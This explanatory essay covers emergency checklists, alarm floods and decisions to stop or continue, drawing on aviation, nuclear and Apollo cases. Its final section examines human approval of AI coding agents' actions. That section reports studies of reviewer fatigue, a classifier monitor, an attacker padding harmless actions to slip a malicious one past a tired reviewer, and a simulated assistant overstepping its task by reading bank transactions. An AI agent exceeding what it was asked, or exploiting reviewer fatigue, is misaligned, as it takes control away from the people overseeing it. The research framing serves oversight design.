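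The crew then switched off the remaining engines, and nearly all the cockpit displays went blank. When the fire commander outside asked them to shut down the outer left engine, the first officer answered that they already had. But the engine kept running for about three hours, beside a leaking wing with hot brakes below, until firefighters stopped it with foam. Software that marks a shutdown complete when the switch moves would also have recorded the engine as off.

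The ATSB concluded that the crew had managed the emergency as a competent team and followed standard procedures. Crew members have since given more dramatic accounts. *Fit for Purpose?* (Shorrock, 2015), written for a magazine published by the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, collects some of them. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, wrote in 2012 of continual alarms and seemingly endless checklists. In 2013, he said that the displays had not made much sense at the most stressful point.

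David Evans, the supervising check captain, recalled 43 messages in the first minute and probably ten more after that. He said dealing with them took nearly two hours. In the investigators' timeline, the aircraft landed about an hour and 46 minutes after the bangs, so he may have been counting the preparations for landing as well as the 50 minutes of initial procedures.

Shorrock argues that the crew regained control by concentrating on what still worked instead of on the many alerts. The official account only partly supports this, because the crew assessed what still worked mainly after spending most of an hour completing the procedures. It is unclear whether they should have spent that long on them. Burian cites this flight when she asks whether pilots with a great many alerts should complete as many of the checklists as possible, and she leaves the question open. Fuel was leaking while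 the crew worked through the procedures, but an immediate landing would have meant landing a heavy aircraft before anyone knew how well it could brake.

### Starting from symptoms

A checklist for a particular failure is useful only to someone who has identified the failure. Burian searched 11 sets of checklists for ones that would help when an aircraft begins to roll or swing sideways on its own. Only two sets had a checklist with that title. In several others, the pilots would have to work out the cause before they could find the right checklist. She suggests putting general recovery actions first and dividing the checklist by cause afterward, as the industry had recently done for smoke and fire.

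Before the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear plant operators had a separate procedure for each kind of accident and had to pick the right one. Afterward, plants adopted symptom-based procedures, which start from the conditions that the crew must preserve. Plants with Westinghouse reactors, a common American type, track six of these conditions in a fixed order of priority: keeping the nuclear reaction stopped, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel from cracking, protecting the containment building, and keeping the right amount of water in the system.

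Suppose the reactor shuts down and the pumps that feed water to the steam generators fail. In outline, the crew would do the following:

1. Start the same procedure as after any emergency shutdown. Its first steps check that the reaction and the turbine have stopped, that emergency equipment has power, and whether the emergency cooling pumps are running or needed. Beside each check is the action to take if the result is wrong.
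2. Have a second person check the six conditions, using a short decision tree for each that ends in a color. Red means that the crew must act on that condition at once.
3. Find that heat removal is red, because the water is low in every steam generator and too little is flowing in. Leave the first procedure for the one that restores heat removal.
4. Try the backup feed pumps, and then other ways of getting water to the steam generators.
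5. If the water falls to a set limit, stop relying on the steam generators. Pump emergency water into the reactor system and open its relief valves on purpose, so that the water carries the heat out.

The crew can do all of this without knowing why the first pumps failed. The procedures also guard against the mistake at Three Mile Island, where the operators cut the emergency water because one tank looked full. Under the newer rules, a crew may stop that water only when several conditions are all met, including that the water is safely below its boiling point and the pressure is steady or rising. The pressure that morning was falling, so the rule would have required the operators to keep the emergency water running.

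The fixed order also helps when two needs conflict. Cold water cools the core but stresses the hot steel of the reactor vessel, and the crew can use the order to determine which danger to deal with first.

Symptom-based procedures still depend on sensors, and they can be slower than a specific remedy when the cause is obvious. The Westinghouse procedures therefore include some diagnosis. In later steps, the crew checks for a broken steam pipe or a leaking tube and moves to the procedure for that fault, while the second person keeps watching the six conditions. Checklists written for individual alerts don't include an equivalent monitoring task.

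### Tests of newer checklists

Linskens tested whether software could take over some of the pilot's steps. With the new display, the pilot pressed a button and the software set the switches it could sense, except those with serious or irreversible effects. This removed 54% of the pilot's steps in one scenario and 63% in the other.

Twelve airline pilots, six with each display, took the role of the pilot who isn't flying in a touchscreen copy of a Boeing 737 cockpit. One scenario was a hydraulic leak. The other was an electrical failure that brought up 12 checklists, with all the alerts arriving within about four seconds. The table gives the median time, in seconds, that each group spent on the checklists:

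| Scenario | Standard display | New display | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical failure | 729 | 501 | 31% |
| Hydraulic leak | 322 | 187 | 42% |

Both differences were statistically significant, but not when Linskens measured the total time the pilots took, including pauses to think. The pilots' ratings of their workload and situational awareness did not differ significantly either, but with only six pilots in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The pilots with the new display were also nine years younger on average, which may have helped them use a touchscreen. They wanted more information about what the software had done, and they often looked up at the switches to check.

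The pilots' choice of airport is more revealing than their speed. In the electrical failure, a checklist called for landing at the nearest suitable airport. The nearest airport offered only a type of area navigation approach that some airlines prohibit after such a failure. Nine of the 12 pilots chose that airport, and none of the 12 appears to have considered whether the approach was still allowed. They had read the instruction but had to work out for themselves what "suitable" meant, and neither display helped with that.

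*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports a control-room experiment in Turin that compared ways of presenting alarms and procedures. The researchers divided 92 participants, mostly engineering students, into four groups that each dealt with the same three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Two groups had procedures on paper, but only one of them had alarms colored by priority. The third group had colored alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus an AI system that recommended actions.

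The procedures were organized by alarm, so a participant with several alarms had to choose one before looking up what to do. In the second fault, participants with paper procedures rated them more helpful when the alarms were colored, at an average of 4.57 against 4.05. The procedures were the same, so the colors may have made it easier to choose the right page. But the difference didn't appear clearly in the other two faults and could be due to chance.

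The AI recommendations did not make the procedures seem more helpful. The average rating from the group that received them fell from 4.26 for the first fault to 3.10 for the third, but ratings fell in every group. The third fault was meant to be the hardest, and it always came last, when people may have been tired. Amazu and colleagues have so far reported only these opinions, not which group controlled the plant best, so the experiment can't yet show whether any of the formats leads to better decisions.

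### When to follow the list and when to depart from it

Crews have difficulty improvising in an emergency because stress affects memory and reasoning more than practiced movements. Burian cites research showing that pilots under time pressure act more accurately and consistently with written guidance. A checklist step that looks pointless may protect something the aircraft will need half an hour later. In addition, two people can check each other only if both know what should come next.

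These reasons apply most strongly to actions that operators cannot reverse. For example, Boeing's checklists require both pilots to agree aloud before one of them disconnects a generator, because only a mechanic can reconnect it. A few seconds of delay usually does less harm than disconnecting the wrong generator.

A crew can justify departing from a checklist because its author could not see the emergency they face. The Qantas crew had evidence of a fuel leak, and a transfer might have moved good fuel into a damaged tank, so they skipped that step and carried on with the rest. Skipping a step for a reason the crew can state is much safer than abandoning the checklists because there are too many, and it lets another crew member object or return to the step if the evidence changes.

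Airlines make some of these exceptions in advance. Two of the three sets of Airbus A320 checklists that Burian examined each included about ten that pilots should use instead of the ones on the screen. Only four of these appeared in both sets, so airlines with the same aircraft disagree about which on-screen checklists to replace.

Lack of time is another good reason to depart from checklists. In 1988, an Aloha Airlines jet lost 18 feet of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. Its crew estimated that they completed all or parts of 17 checklists from memory in the 13 minutes before landing, about 46 seconds each. The Qantas crew averaged just under a minute per message, if Evans's count is right. The Delft pilots with the standard display took about a minute per checklist in the electrical failure.

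A minute each is only a rough estimate, because these tasks were very different and some messages need no action. But it is enough to show that a crew with 20 checklists and ten minutes of fuel can't finish them all. That crew should do the checklists that affect control of the aircraft and the landing, and leave the rest.

### Signs that a checklist is failing

A crew absorbed in a checklist may not notice that it has stopped helping. Several signs are visible to anyone in the room:

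- A step keeps coming back. Repeating it once is a reasonable check, as with the Qantas extinguishers, but after that the crew should suspect the sensor, or the checklist itself.
- Someone has skipped a step, often after an interruption. Burian notes that people remember a series of actions as a unit and lose their place when something breaks it up. In some paper checklists, she also found that a question near the top of a new page was easy to miss.
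- One checklist leads to another, which leads straight to a third. Burian found a few that did this for no clear reason.
- The screen shows a step as complete, but the system hasn't responded.
- Messages from other people go unanswered. Cabin crew on the Qantas flight tried to tell the captain about the damaged wing and got no response.
- Nobody can say how much fuel or time is left, or who is flying.

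The last sign is the most urgent, because an aircraft can crash while its crew is completing a checklist correctly. For the same reason, one pilot should keep flying while another works on the fault. Linskens cites NASA simulator tests of six failures on a Boeing 737, in which pilots working alone reported a much higher workload than pilots in a crew of two, and sometimes abandoned the checklist for more vital tasks. In one failure, a lone pilot took five times as long to find the problem. Whoever plans work for a single supervisor should assume that in an emergency either the checklist or the main task will go unattended for a while, and should arrange for a second person to join quickly.

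## Deciding whether to continue or stop

Sometimes a checklist includes an instruction to stop, so the supervisor doesn't have to decide. More often, the supervisor has to choose while still unsure whether the fault is real. How sure they need to be depends on how much harm would come from stopping for a false alarm and from continuing with a real fault.

Suppose an alert has sounded, and the supervisor puts the probability of a real fault at p. If they stop and nothing was wrong, they lose F, which might be an hour's production or a missed departure. If they continue and the fault is real, they lose M more than they would have lost by stopping. On average, stopping wastes (1 − p) × F and continuing wastes p × M. Stopping is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

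p > F ÷ (F + M)

The right-hand side is the stopping threshold. If M is 99 times F, the threshold is 1%, so the supervisor should stop even for an alert that is 98% likely to be false. The earlier pump alert is true about 15% of the time, so it justifies stopping whenever M is more than 5.5 times F.

Supervisors rarely know F and M precisely, but rough figures are often enough. If M is between 50 and 200 times F, the threshold is between 0.5% and 2%, and an alert with a 15% chance of being correct is well above it. M is hardest to estimate when it includes deaths, so two people who agree on how reliable an alert is may still disagree about stopping.

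### What moves the threshold

Often a stop costs the same whether or not the fault is real. The threshold is then simply the cost of stopping divided by the cost of letting a real fault run. If letting it run costs 100 units, the thresholds are:

| What stopping involves | Cost of stopping | Stop if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| A brief pause that the supervisor can undo | 0.1 | 0.1% |
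| An ordinary shutdown | 1 | 1% |
| A stop that is itself dangerous | 60 | 60% |
| A stop more dangerous than the fault | 120 | never |

When pausing would do little harm, a supervisor should pause even on evidence much too weak to justify a shutdown. But a pause can do more harm if the situation gets worse in the meantime. The Qantas crew effectively paused their flight by circling near Singapore, and fuel leaked from the wing while they did.

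Waiting can also be better than either stopping or continuing. Suppose stopping a pump needlessly costs $10,000, and leaving it running during a real fault costs $90,000 more than stopping it. Stopping then has the lower expected cost when the chance of a fault is above 10%. One alert has sounded, and the chance of a fault is now 15%. A second, independent detector will report in a minute. By Bayes' rule, the chance will rise to 77% if its alert sounds and fall to 2% if it doesn't.

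Stopping at once costs $8,500 on average, and continuing regardless costs $13,800. Waiting a minute and stopping only if the second alert sounds costs $1,800, plus any damage a real fault does in that minute. The supervisor should therefore wait, even though the first alert was already above the threshold, unless the delay would add more than about $48,000 to the cost of a real fault.

Waiting is useless if the answer couldn't change the decision, or if it arrives when stopping no longer helps.

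### The Apollo 11 landing alarms

During the first Moon landing, on July 20, 1969, the controllers could wait only seconds before deciding whether to abort. An abort could not lift the lunar module immediately, so below a certain height, which depended on how fast it was descending, the module would hit the surface before it began to climb. Eugene Kranz, the flight director in charge of the landing team in Houston, calls this region the "dead man's box" in *Oral History 2 Transcript* (1999). The controllers had to decide before the module reached it, because their data were about three seconds old and they needed time to react and speak to the crew.

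Kranz recalls that for a couple of weeks in the final month of training, they either waited too long and crashed or aborted when they didn't have to.

Near the end of the training, Richard Koos, who ran the simulations, had his team set off a computer alarm that the controllers had never studied. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, decided they had to abort, and they did. Kranz thought they had handled it correctly and was furious with Koos for spoiling a landing practice. Koos told them they should have checked whether the guidance and navigation still worked and the thrusters were still firing, and considered an abort only if something else was wrong too. Bales studied the alarms that evening and phoned Kranz late at night to say Koos was right.

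Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* says the simulation took place on July 5, 11 days before launch, and that Koos gave the team four more hours of alarm training the next day. Kranz told Bales to work out rules for every program alarm, and Bales passed the job to Jack Garman, a NASA engineer who supported him from a back room. collectSPACE's *Jack Garman, NASA engineer who 'saved' Apollo 11 from alarms, dies* (2016) reports that Garman wrote the list by hand and put it under the glass on his console.

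During Apollo 11's descent to the Moon, the computer raised alarms 5 minutes 16 seconds after the engine lit, and then at 5:56, 9:12, 9:38 and 9:54. The third was a 1201 and the others were 1202s. *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter to NASA from the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, which programmed the computer, explains both codes. Every job the computer ran needed one of eight small blocks of memory until it finished. Jobs with more complicated mathematics also needed one of five larger areas. Code 1202 meant that no small block was free, and code 1201 meant that no larger area was free.

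The main navigation and guidance job started every two seconds, whether or not the previous run had finished. When something slowed the computer down, unfinished copies of the job piled up until they had used all the memory. The software then issued the alarm and restarted itself. It threw out the backlog and resumed only the jobs programmers had marked as essential, so the computer kept steering the spacecraft but dropped some of the displays the astronauts had requested.

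The slowdown came from a radar meant for the later rendezvous with the other Apollo spacecraft. Its switch was in the position that the crew's checklist specified, and in that position its electronics could send the computer 12,800 pulses a second. The computer took 11.72 millionths of a second to count each pulse, which used up 15% of its time, and the programmers had left a margin of about 10%. Peter Adler, one of those programmers, instead recalls in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (1998) that jobs for processing radar data had filled the memory. The letter, which the laboratory sent about two weeks after the landing, is probably more reliable.

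Nobody in Houston knew any of this when Neil Armstrong asked for a reading on the first 1202. Garman found the code on his list, which showed that the landing could continue if the alarm didn't recur too often. Bales asked whether anyone could see a problem with guidance, navigation or control. Nobody could, so he said "go". When later alarms came, Garman shouted "Same type!" and Bales repeated it.

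If the alarm had been the kind that makes the computer halt and wait for instructions, Kranz says, the team would have aborted at once unless the spacecraft was very close to the surface. Bales therefore needed to know which kind of alarm the 1202 was and whether the essential functions still worked, but not what had caused it. A crew with a symptom-based procedure is in much the same position.

The team also had other work to do during the alarms. While half of the team dealt with them, the other half was deciding whether the crew should accept altitude data from the landing radar. The computer's estimate of its altitude could have been wrong by 8,000 to 10,000 feet, and the crew couldn't remove the radar data once they had accepted it.

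### How much was preparation and how much was luck

The best evidence that preparation matters is that Bales got the same type of alarm twice, 15 days apart, and called an abort in the simulation but not in the real landing. Garman said in 2001 that if Bales had called an abort during the landing, the crew might well have obeyed. Adler says the programmers had also prepared by testing the restarts extensively, so there was good reason to believe the computer would keep flying the spacecraft.

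Koos's choice of that type of alarm so close to the launch was partly luck, though less than it seems, because Garman, an engineer who knew the software well, had helped the trainers pick failures that could plausibly happen. It was also lucky that Bales got the simulation wrong, because if he had guessed correctly, Kranz might never have demanded a complete list.

But NASA and its contractors had not prepared for the cause of the alarms. According to the MIT letter, some people knew about the radar's electronics and many others knew what a 15% loss of computer time would do to the landing, but they "never got together on the subject". The simulators didn't reproduce the connection between the radar and the computer. The alarms might never have happened, according to the letter, if hardware engineers had reviewed the crew's checklist.

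The rule was also vaguer than it sounds, because Garman's phrase "too often" had no number attached, and the last three alarms came within 42 seconds. According to the letter, a restart can cure a temporary overload, but a permanent one is very dangerous. The radar kept sending pulses throughout. The alarms stopped only after Armstrong reduced the computer's work by taking over part of the steering, which he did to get past a field of boulders. He said later that the alarms had kept the crew from studying the landing area, so continuing had a drawback even when it was the correct decision.

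### Takeoff decision speed

Airline pilots face a similar choice on every takeoff, and regulators and airlines have made much of the decision for them. As a plane accelerates, it needs more runway to stop and has less left. V1 is the speed at which the pilots' response to a serious fault changes from stopping to continuing the takeoff. The FAA's *AC 120-62* (1994) defines it as both the highest speed by which pilots must begin a stop to be sure of finishing it on the runway and any paved overrun area, and the lowest speed from which they can be sure of taking off safely after the most critical engine fails.

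The list of faults that justify stopping a takeoff gets shorter as the plane speeds up. ICAO's *Takeoff Safety* gives eight reasons to stop at low speed, including system failures, unusual noises and burst tires. At high speed it gives only two: an engine failure or fire, and an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly. Airlines usually switch to the short list at 80 or 100 knots. Beyond V1, pilots should continue even if an engine fails, unless the plane is unsafe to fly, for example because several engines have failed or the nose won't lift.

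A minor alert at high speed therefore can't improve the decision and could make it worse. The FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010) advises manufacturers to hold back an alert when the crew could create a hazard by responding to it or being distracted by it, and to test that holding it back does no harm. The software on most modern airliners holds back such alerts from about 80 knots until the plane has climbed to about 1,500 feet, according to *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), a study from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. Any alert that still sounds during that period deserves more attention than it would at the gate.

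Pilots need this help because they have little time. An airliner gains three to six knots every second, so it gains 9 to 18 knots while a pilot thinks for three seconds. Van Es cites a 1970 Qantas simulator study in which an engine failed without warning just before V1. In 14% of cases, at least two seconds passed before anyone called out the failure. In 35%, at least two more seconds passed before the pilot reacted. In a later experiment at Cranfield, pilots reacted faster as speed increased, but more slowly again close to V1.

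The FAA's *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* estimates that Western-built jets made 143,000 rejected takeoffs up to 2003. Ninety-seven ended in an accident or serious incident in which the plane ran off the end of the runway. More than three-quarters began at 80 knots or less, and these almost never caused an accident. About 2% began above 120 knots. If all 97 overruns came from that group, roughly one in 30 of its takeoffs ended that way.

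In 55% of the 97 rejected takeoffs, the pilots began stopping above V1, and in about 52% of the 97, the plane could have flown. The guide also found virtually no commercial flights on which the crew chose to continue the takeoff and the plane then couldn't fly. This supports a very high threshold for stopping after V1.

Van Es looked at 135 accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which the stop began after V1. In 90% of them, the plane could not stop on the runway. That is not the risk of stopping after V1 in general, since he left out stops that ended uneventfully. He also judged whether each crew should have stopped, before and after the industry introduced new training material in 1993:

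| Should the crew have stopped? | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| No | 51% | 44% |
| Yes | 33% | 32% |
| Unknown | 16% | 24% |

Among the cases van Es could classify, the share of wrong decisions barely changed, from 60% to 58%. As a share of all cases, wrong decisions appear to fall more, mostly because he could classify fewer of the later ones. The rate of such accidents fell by about a quarter, perhaps partly because engines and tires improved and alerts were held back.

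He adds that his verdicts are "clearly in hindsight". One captain at Frankfurt heard a loud bang and felt vibration worse than any he had known in an aircraft. He concluded that the plane wasn't safe to fly and stopped. A tire had burst. Pilots train mainly for engine failures, which they can recognize from their instruments. But about 80% of these late stops had other causes, and there is little guidance on what makes an aircraft unsafe to fly.

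Investigators are cautious about judging these decisions too. *500 Meters to Spare* (Lacagnina, 2011) describes a first officer who rejected a takeoff after V1 because he believed the plane was unsafe. The Dutch Safety Board called such a stop improper and unsafe in principle, but neither faulted nor condoned his decision. OPSGROUP, which shares safety information among flight crews, cites a 2017 accident involving an MD-83 as proof that a late stop is sometimes right.

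Clear rules don't prevent slips either. EASA, the European aviation regulator, has publicized a June 2024 takeoff from London Gatwick in which an automated voice called "V1", the cue for the first officer to move his hand from the thrust levers to the control column. Instead, he pulled the levers back, briefly pushed them forward again, and then abandoned the takeoff above V1, stopping with about 700 meters of runway left. He couldn't explain why he had done it.

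### The pull to carry on

People who are busy carrying out a plan tend to continue with it even as evidence against it builds up. Aviation psychologists call this plan continuation. The staff at Milford Haven did this when they kept their unit running.

Kranz describes an earlier case at NASA, the fire that killed three astronauts on January 27, 1967, during a launch-pad test of the first Apollo spacecraft. A test two days before had also gone badly, with problems in communications and life support. On the day of the fire, the controllers had more communication trouble and several holds, and Kranz remembers "slowly staggering through the countdown". They all knew that the pure oxygen in the cabin was dangerous, but earlier flights had used it safely. The following Monday, Kranz told his controllers that any of them could have called off the test and none had.

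Part of the explanation may be that people judge each sign by itself. Suppose the chance that something is seriously wrong starts at 1 in 1,000, and the stopping threshold is 1%. Six small problems appear during the day, and each is three times as likely if something is wrong as if nothing is. Taken alone, each raises the chance only to 0.3%, so nobody stops. Taken together, they raise it past the threshold at the third problem and to 42% by the sixth:

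| Problems so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that something is wrong | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 20% | 42% |

As with the pump's alerts, the calculation holds only if the problems are independent.

The main objection to the idea of plan continuation is that investigators look for ignored warning signs after something has gone wrong, and they can nearly always find some. The Apollo 11 landing had many such signs. Radio contact was so poor that Kranz approved the descent on data he knew was stale. The spacecraft was moving at the wrong speed, an electrical meter had failed, and the computer raised five alarms. Near the surface, the controllers were estimating the remaining fuel by eye from a trace of the throttle position, a method that had been accurate to within ten seconds in training. When they called 30 seconds, Kranz decided not to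 order an abort whatever happened. The crew touched down at about the 15-second mark. If they had crashed, an inquiry could have cited the same signs as evidence of a textbook case of plan continuation.

Accident files also leave out the times when continuing was right. The FAA's guide notes that airlines rarely report takeoffs that crews successfully continued despite a warning light or a burst tire near V1. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often continuing is a mistake. People also stop when they should continue. This was the more common error among the pilots in van Es's study, and Kranz's team made both errors in training.

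### Judgement, limits and a default to stop

An organization can leave the decision to the supervisor's judgement at the time, set limits beforehand, or require a stop unless someone shows that the alert is false.

Before Apollo 11, NASA's managers argued about how much data controllers had to be receiving for the landing to go ahead. Many wanted a precise requirement, partly so they could explain any crash. Kranz and his superior, Chris Kraft, wanted to leave the decision to the flight director, and they won. When the data dropped out just before the descent, Kranz delayed the decision by about 40 seconds, got a brief burst of data, and asked each controller to decide based on the last good reading. A strict requirement might have made him give up one of his two chances to land. But he says this was the only rule that bothered him, because it was a pure judgement call. It also left the decision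 to someone who strongly wanted to land and had several other problems to deal with.

A limit set in advance makes gradual deterioration easier to notice, because operators can compare each new reading with the limit instead of with the slightly better reading before it. Just before the descent, Bales reported that the spacecraft's speed error was halfway to the preset abort limit. The error stayed constant, which suggested a navigation error rather than a worsening guidance fault, so the team continued. Limits work less well when the measurement is wrong or when the people who set them never considered the situation.

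If the default is to stop, the supervisor doesn't have to prove there is a fault before stopping. Many airlines use a similar rule early in the takeoff, when pilots reject the takeoff for any failure or warning they see. For the pump, stopping at every alert would catch 90 real faults in 10,000 checks but cause 495 needless stops. If M is 99 times F, the needless stops cause a loss of 495F, while catching the faults prevents a loss of 8,910F. If M is only three times F, the loss from needless stops is nearly twice the loss prevented. Quick checks could reduce the needless stops to 95 if they let supervisors identify 400 of the false alerts in time without dismissing any real ones.

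Stopping by default is particularly useful in an alert flood, because alerts that nobody has time to read still lead to a stop. If the default is to continue, a real fault can go unaddressed when its alert is missed. However, supervisors who tire of needless stops may start declaring alerts false without checking them properly.

A takeoff uses all three approaches in less than a minute. Pilots stop for almost anything at first, then only for a short list of faults, and after V1 only if they judge the plane unsafe to fly. They have the least time in the last stage, which depends most on their judgement. Van Es recommends clearer descriptions of what makes a plane unsafe and practice with failures other than engine failures. Both would probably help more at that stage than another reminder not to stop after V1.

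A default to stop also works only if the system is safe while stopped. When a single Waymo car reached an intersection with its traffic lights out, waiting for a person's answer was sensible and caused little disruption, but in the San Francisco power cut so many cars waited at once that they added to the traffic jams. Whoever chooses this default should work out beforehand how long the system can safely stay stopped and what happens if many parts of it stop at once.

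## Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time

Many AI coding agents also stop for approval by default. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug on a booking website, and the agent reads the code, edits files, runs commands and checks the results until the job seems finished. It asks for permission before steps that could do damage. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code that the developer checks afterwards.

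An approval prompt typically shows the command the agent wants to run or the file it wants to change. The developer approves or rejects it, and can often tell the agent not to ask about that kind of action again. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, by the AI company Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code long asked by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). If fixing the bug takes 20 rounds of editing a file and running the tests, the developer gets 40 prompts.

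One developer complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Taken literally, that is 60 prompts in ten minutes, six times the rate that process industries call an alarm flood.

### What people do with the prompts

That complaint comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

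Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that those who reviewed their agents' code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

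These are people's own accounts of their habits. Anthropic's usage data show that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a high approval rate doesn't by itself show careless review. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected only to danger would approve 99.9%. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

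### People against a classifier

To test whether people notice dangerous actions when approving them one at a time, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

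The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that reviews actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
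|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The two checks' errors were apparently not independent, although six commands is a small number to base this on.

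Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rejection rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may be overrepresented in the later results. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous command.

Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the commands early on, when they had seen few prompts. They were looking for something rare among requests that had all been harmless so far, while trying to get other work done.

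The rejections still carried some information about danger. If users reject about 3% of ordinary prompts and testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous ones, a rejection multiplies the odds of danger by about 4.5, compared with 18 for the pump alert. The 4.5 estimate is rough because the two rates come from different groups of people and users also reject harmless actions they don't want.

### Attention as a limited supply

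If each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about more actions could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple model. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

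chance of catching = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onward.

Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, deliberately chosen to include many hard cases, and labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. Turan then moved the threshold to find the setting that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

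| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the share of actions sent for review is below the best level, too many dangerous actions skip the reviewer, and when it is above that level, the reviewer is too tired to catch the ones that arrive. Sorkin and Woods described the same trade-off for alerts, but here the reviewer gets worse with each case instead of simply running out of time.

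Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, an attacker who uses 50 harmless actions has a 40% chance of getting the malicious one approved. If the system sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the chance rises above zero.

No real reviewer took part, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The labels are also uncertain, because three AI personas playing reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. The cautious persona called 45 of the 125 actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

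Compared with the results of Anthropic's test on people, Turan's curve looks much too high. Turan's exhausted reviewer still catches 20% of dangerous actions, which is more than Anthropic's testers caught when they were fresh. The curve's shape may well be right, since the testers did get worse with more prompts. But if fresh reviewers catch only 17%, sending them fewer prompts of the same kind can't raise detection much above that. Raising it further would require different prompts, or reviewers who have a reason to expect danger.

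### Whether people review plans better

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. That may be true, but the same gap could appear even if people reviewed plans and actions with equal care.

A plan bundles many actions. If it has 16 steps and the developer would object to each one 3% of the time, independently, the developer would object to something in 39% of such plans. Rejecting a plan may also be a milder objection than rejecting a command. A developer who sends a plan back often just wants a different approach, which is easy to request because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

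The survey by Wu and colleagues fits this second explanation. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% said they had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. Most of the common reasons are much easier to see in a plan than in a single command. So developers may well judge an agent's direction better from a plan, but that wouldn't necessarily help them notice that one of its steps deletes the wrong database.

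People can also review at a higher level by setting rules in advance, but the only direct test of this went badly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

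One group approved or rejected every action and blocked 60% of the seven. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model picked out, including all seven, and blocked 54%. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked about 40%.

The rules failed mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked. A "never" rule on private data would have blocked every unwanted action in that category and no wanted ones, but only ten of 35 people chose it. Yan recruited some of the third group later, so assignment to the groups was not fully random, and the difference between the second and third groups was not statistically reliable after correction.

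The first group's 60% is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. It probably helped that Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, in plain language and with no other work to do, and that more than a third of the actions were ones they hadn't asked for. They also found it easier to spot overreach than to agree that it was bad. For example, 88% of the first group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind.

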